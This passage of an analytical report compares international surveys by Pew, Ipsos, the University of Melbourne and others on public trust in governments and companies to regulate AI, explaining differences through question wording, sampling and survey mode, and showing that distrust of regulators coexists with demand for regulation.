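| Netherlands | 68% | 48% | +20 | Telephone |
| Australia | 65% | 46% | +19 | Panel |
| Britain | 57% | 39% | +18 | Telephone |
| United States | 44% | 31% | +13 | Panel |
| Türkiye | 60% | 48% | +12 | Face to face |
| Japan | 41% | 32% | +9 | Telephone |
| South Africa | 64% | 55% | +9 | Face to face |
| South Korea | 55% | 46% | +9 | Telephone |
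| Sweden | 55% | 46% | +9 | Telephone |
| France | 47% | 42% | +5 | Telephone |
| Spain | 55% | 55% | 0 | Telephone |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% | −2 | Face to face |
| Poland | 53% | 61% | −8 | Telephone |
| Brazil | 36% | 48% | −12 | Face to face |
| Italy | 37% | 50% | −13 | Telephone |
| Mexico | 50% | 67% | −17 | Face to face |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% | −28 | Face to face |
| **Average** | **56%** | **49%** | **+6** | |

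Countries' trust levels in the two surveys are only weakly correlated, at about 0.3. This comes almost entirely from India and Indonesia, where trust is high in both surveys. Among the other 19 countries, the correlation is about zero.

### Why the American figures differ

The 13-point difference for the United States is about three times what chance would produce. Timing cannot explain it, because Pew interviewed Americans from 24 to 30 March 2025, in the middle of Ipsos's fieldwork. Nor can undecided people, who made up 9% of Pew's sample and 11% of Ipsos's. Without them, trust is 48% in one survey and 35% in the other, still a 13-point difference.

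The remaining possible explanations are the sample and the wording. Ipsos asked about "the government", while Pew asked about the country. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) reports how much confidence members of Pew's own panel had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In August 2024, 29% had at least some confidence, and in February 2026, 25% did. If wording made no difference, American trust would have had to rise 15 points by March 2025 and then fall 19, so it is much more likely that the wording affected the answers.

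This also makes it less likely that Ipsos's use of volunteers explains the difference, since a random sample gave a figure for the government even lower than 31%. It is impossible to tell from these surveys which change in wording mattered. The later question asked about the government instead of the country, and about "confidence" instead of "trust". It also offered five levels instead of four, with "some" in the middle, and did not include China in the same list. Giving each version to a random half of one sample would settle this.

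### Why the other countries differ

Naming the government may also have lowered Ipsos's figure for Hungary, where 33% trusted the government, compared with 56% who trusted the country in Pew's survey. But this difference in wording can't be the whole explanation, because Pew's figures are lower than Ipsos's in six countries.

Live interviewing does not explain the pattern either. People may answer an interviewer more politely than a screen, which would raise Pew's figures in the countries where it interviewed by telephone or face to face. But Pew's figures exceed Ipsos's by more in Australia and the United States, where Pew used panels (16 points on average), than in the telephone countries (10 points). In the face-to-face countries, Pew's figures are 2 points lower than Ipsos's.

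Sampling is a better explanation for Mexico and Brazil, where Ipsos's samples lean towards better-off people, who tend to be more satisfied with AI regulation. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between late 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among people with high incomes, 69% thought existing AI regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes.

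The gap in Argentina is harder to explain, because Ipsos considers its sample there representative. The Melbourne study was also online, and it found that at least half of Argentines had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. Developing and using AI is different from regulating it, but together with Pew's 33%, this finding makes Ipsos's 61% look doubtful. Argentina is therefore weak evidence for Ipsos's theory that trust in the regulator keeps people calm about AI.

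The Melbourne study also asked people whether they agreed that AI rules and safeguards were adequate. Across the 20 countries in all three surveys, those answers have a correlation of about 0.6 with Ipsos's trust figures and 0.3 with Pew's. Without India, the correlations are 0.5 and −0.1. Ipsos and the Melbourne team both surveyed people online and asked them to agree or disagree with statements, while Pew did not use such statements and mostly did not survey people online. So the survey method may explain a good part of how countries rank. Or Ipsos's question may capture people's opinion of current rules better than Pew's does.

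### Trust in the EU, the United States and China

Pew's list also shows how people rate foreign regulators. The figures are medians across the 25 countries.

| Regulator | Trust | Little or no trust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

The median share of people who trusted the EU was 54% in the nine member countries and 48% in the others. China's median was low, but trust in it varied widely, from 7% in Japan to 79% in Nigeria. In Indonesia, South Africa, Argentina and Mexico, more people trusted China than trusted either the EU or the United States. In Nigeria, 46% trusted their own country, far fewer than trusted any of the three foreign powers.

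Pew surveyed the subject again in 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presented the survey in September 2026. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). The newspaper reports that China was again ahead of the United States or the EU in a number of countries, and that Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were among the places where people trusted it more. None of those four countries took part in 2025, so their results do not show a shift towards China. The results about foreign powers also do not update the 55% figure for people's own countries.

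### Governments and companies on the same scale

Ipsos found trust in governments six points higher than trust in companies, but it asked about a different task for each. Most surveys that ask about the same or a similar task, and use the same scale for both, find more trust in companies.

The Melbourne study is the largest of these. Gillespie and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in various institutions "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public" on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

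| Confidence in | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced economies** | | | |
| Big technology companies | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Commercial organisations | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Government | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| **Emerging economies** | | | |
| Big technology companies | 16% | 29% | 55% |
| Commercial organisations | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| Government | 35% | 26% | 39% |

More people are confident in big technology companies than in governments, whether or not "moderate" answers count as confidence. For commercial organisations, such as banks and retailers, the result depends on that choice. When moderate answers are included, as they are in the study, commercial organisations lead governments in advanced economies by 60% to 58%. If only high confidence counts, governments lead by three points in advanced economies and tie with commercial organisations in emerging ones. Universities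 and healthcare institutions did better than all three, with 78% to 88% of people at least moderately confident in them.

The two questions Pew asks Americans differ a little more from each other. In February 2026, 33% of 5,119 adults had at least some confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 25% had at least some confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In August 2024 the figures were 32% and 29%, so the lead for companies grew mostly because confidence in the government fell.

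*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 1,048 American adults for the polling company Morning Consult. Respondents said whether each of 16 people or institutions could be trusted with the same task, using AI responsibly. Net trust, the percentage who said yes minus the percentage who said no, was −14 for AI companies, −18 for large technology companies and −28 for the federal government, the lowest of the 16. State and local government scored −22. Banks and retailers, which Ipsos's company question also covers, scored −7 and −11.

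None of this shows that people would rather have companies write the rules. A question about developing and using AI favours technology companies because that is their business, just as a question about regulation favours governments. The Melbourne study comes closest to a fair comparison on governing AI. It asked who should regulate AI and let people support as many options as they liked. 69% agreed that government or existing regulators should, 65% that the industry should, and 71% that the two should do it together, while 76% wanted international law. But people can want the government to regulate AI without trusting it to do so well.

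### Whether people are judging AI policy or the government in general

In the Melbourne study, 83% of respondents were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. When people say whether they trust the government to regulate AI, they may therefore just be saying what they think of the government in general. The best test would be to ask the same people about both their government in general and its handling of AI, and compare the answers across countries. The available evidence is less direct, but much of it supports this explanation.

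In India, only 46% of Pew's respondents said they had heard or read even a little about AI, yet 89% trusted India to regulate it, and 71% of the whole sample had "a lot" of trust. At least 43% of the sample therefore expressed trust without saying they had heard of AI, though Pew did give respondents a one-sentence description of it. Pew's result is better evidence of trust than Ipsos's 65% because Pew did not ask people to agree with a statement. But the trust seems to be in India much more than in any AI policy.

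People's trust in a foreign government or the EU to regulate AI is also linked to their overall opinion of it. Poushter and colleagues found that 57% of Turks with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the figures for the EU were 61% and 17%.

Americans' answers changed along party lines when the presidency changed hands. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), gives the share with little or no confidence. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

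| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Democrats' confidence in the government fell by 20 points, but their confidence in companies fell by only 6. Among Republicans, the two changes were nearly the same size, so their improved view of the government may be part of a better mood about AI or the country. Some people may also have been reacting to the new administration's AI policy.

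Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026. Respondents were asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election, would have done better or worse than Donald Trump at regulating AI. Among Democrats, 73% said better and 4% worse, while 8% of Republicans said better and 68% worse. The split was wider on the economy, where 11% of all respondents expected no difference, compared with 24% on AI. People seem to judge AI regulation by party, but somewhat less than they do older issues such as the economy.

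Party loyalty also doesn't explain why overall confidence is so low, since 61% of Republicans in 2026 lacked confidence in a government led by their own party. The reason could be a general distrust of government or a specific doubt that any government can keep up with AI.

### Distrust of the regulator is not opposition to regulation

People who distrust the government over AI may expect its rules to be too weak or too strict. The Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), a group of universities that surveys all 50 American states, asked nearly 21,000 adults online which they feared. *AI across America* (CHIP50, 2025) found that in every state, more people worried about too little federal regulation than about too much. Nationally, 41% thought the government would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were unsure.

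The results reproduced by Stanford HAI show a large difference by age. Among people aged 65 and over, 51% feared too little regulation and 16% too much, compared with 38% and 35% among those under 30. The difference by party was smaller. Republicans feared too little regulation more than too much by 40% to 28%, and Democrats by 45% to 27%.

The 27% probably overstates opposition to regulation, because the question had no option for "about right". The Annenberg survey included that option, though it asked what the government had done so far rather than what it would do. 65% of its respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little and 7% too much.

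Those results can be combined with Pew's, since both surveys used randomly recruited panels at about the same time. If 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI and 67% have little or no confidence in it to do so, at least 32% must both want more regulation and distrust the regulator. Among Democrats, the figures are 77% and 74%, so at least half must hold both views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that 57% of Democrats wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead.

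Demand for regulation is high in most other countries too. In the Melbourne study, 70% of people said that AI regulation was needed. The share ranged from 86% in Finland, where only 23% thought existing rules and safeguards adequate, to 48% in India, where 73% did. So trust can go with less demand for new rules, presumably because people think the existing ones are enough.

Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025), in *Click, Trust, Rule*, found even broader support in a survey by Ipsos and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Of 13,515 internet users in 16 economies, 82% agreed that their government needed to do more to regulate AI. The figure is likely to be somewhat high, because people could only agree or disagree with a call for more regulation. Agreement varied little by region, from 80% in North America and Latin America to 86% in Africa, although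 trust in AI itself was 31% in North America and 76% in Africa.
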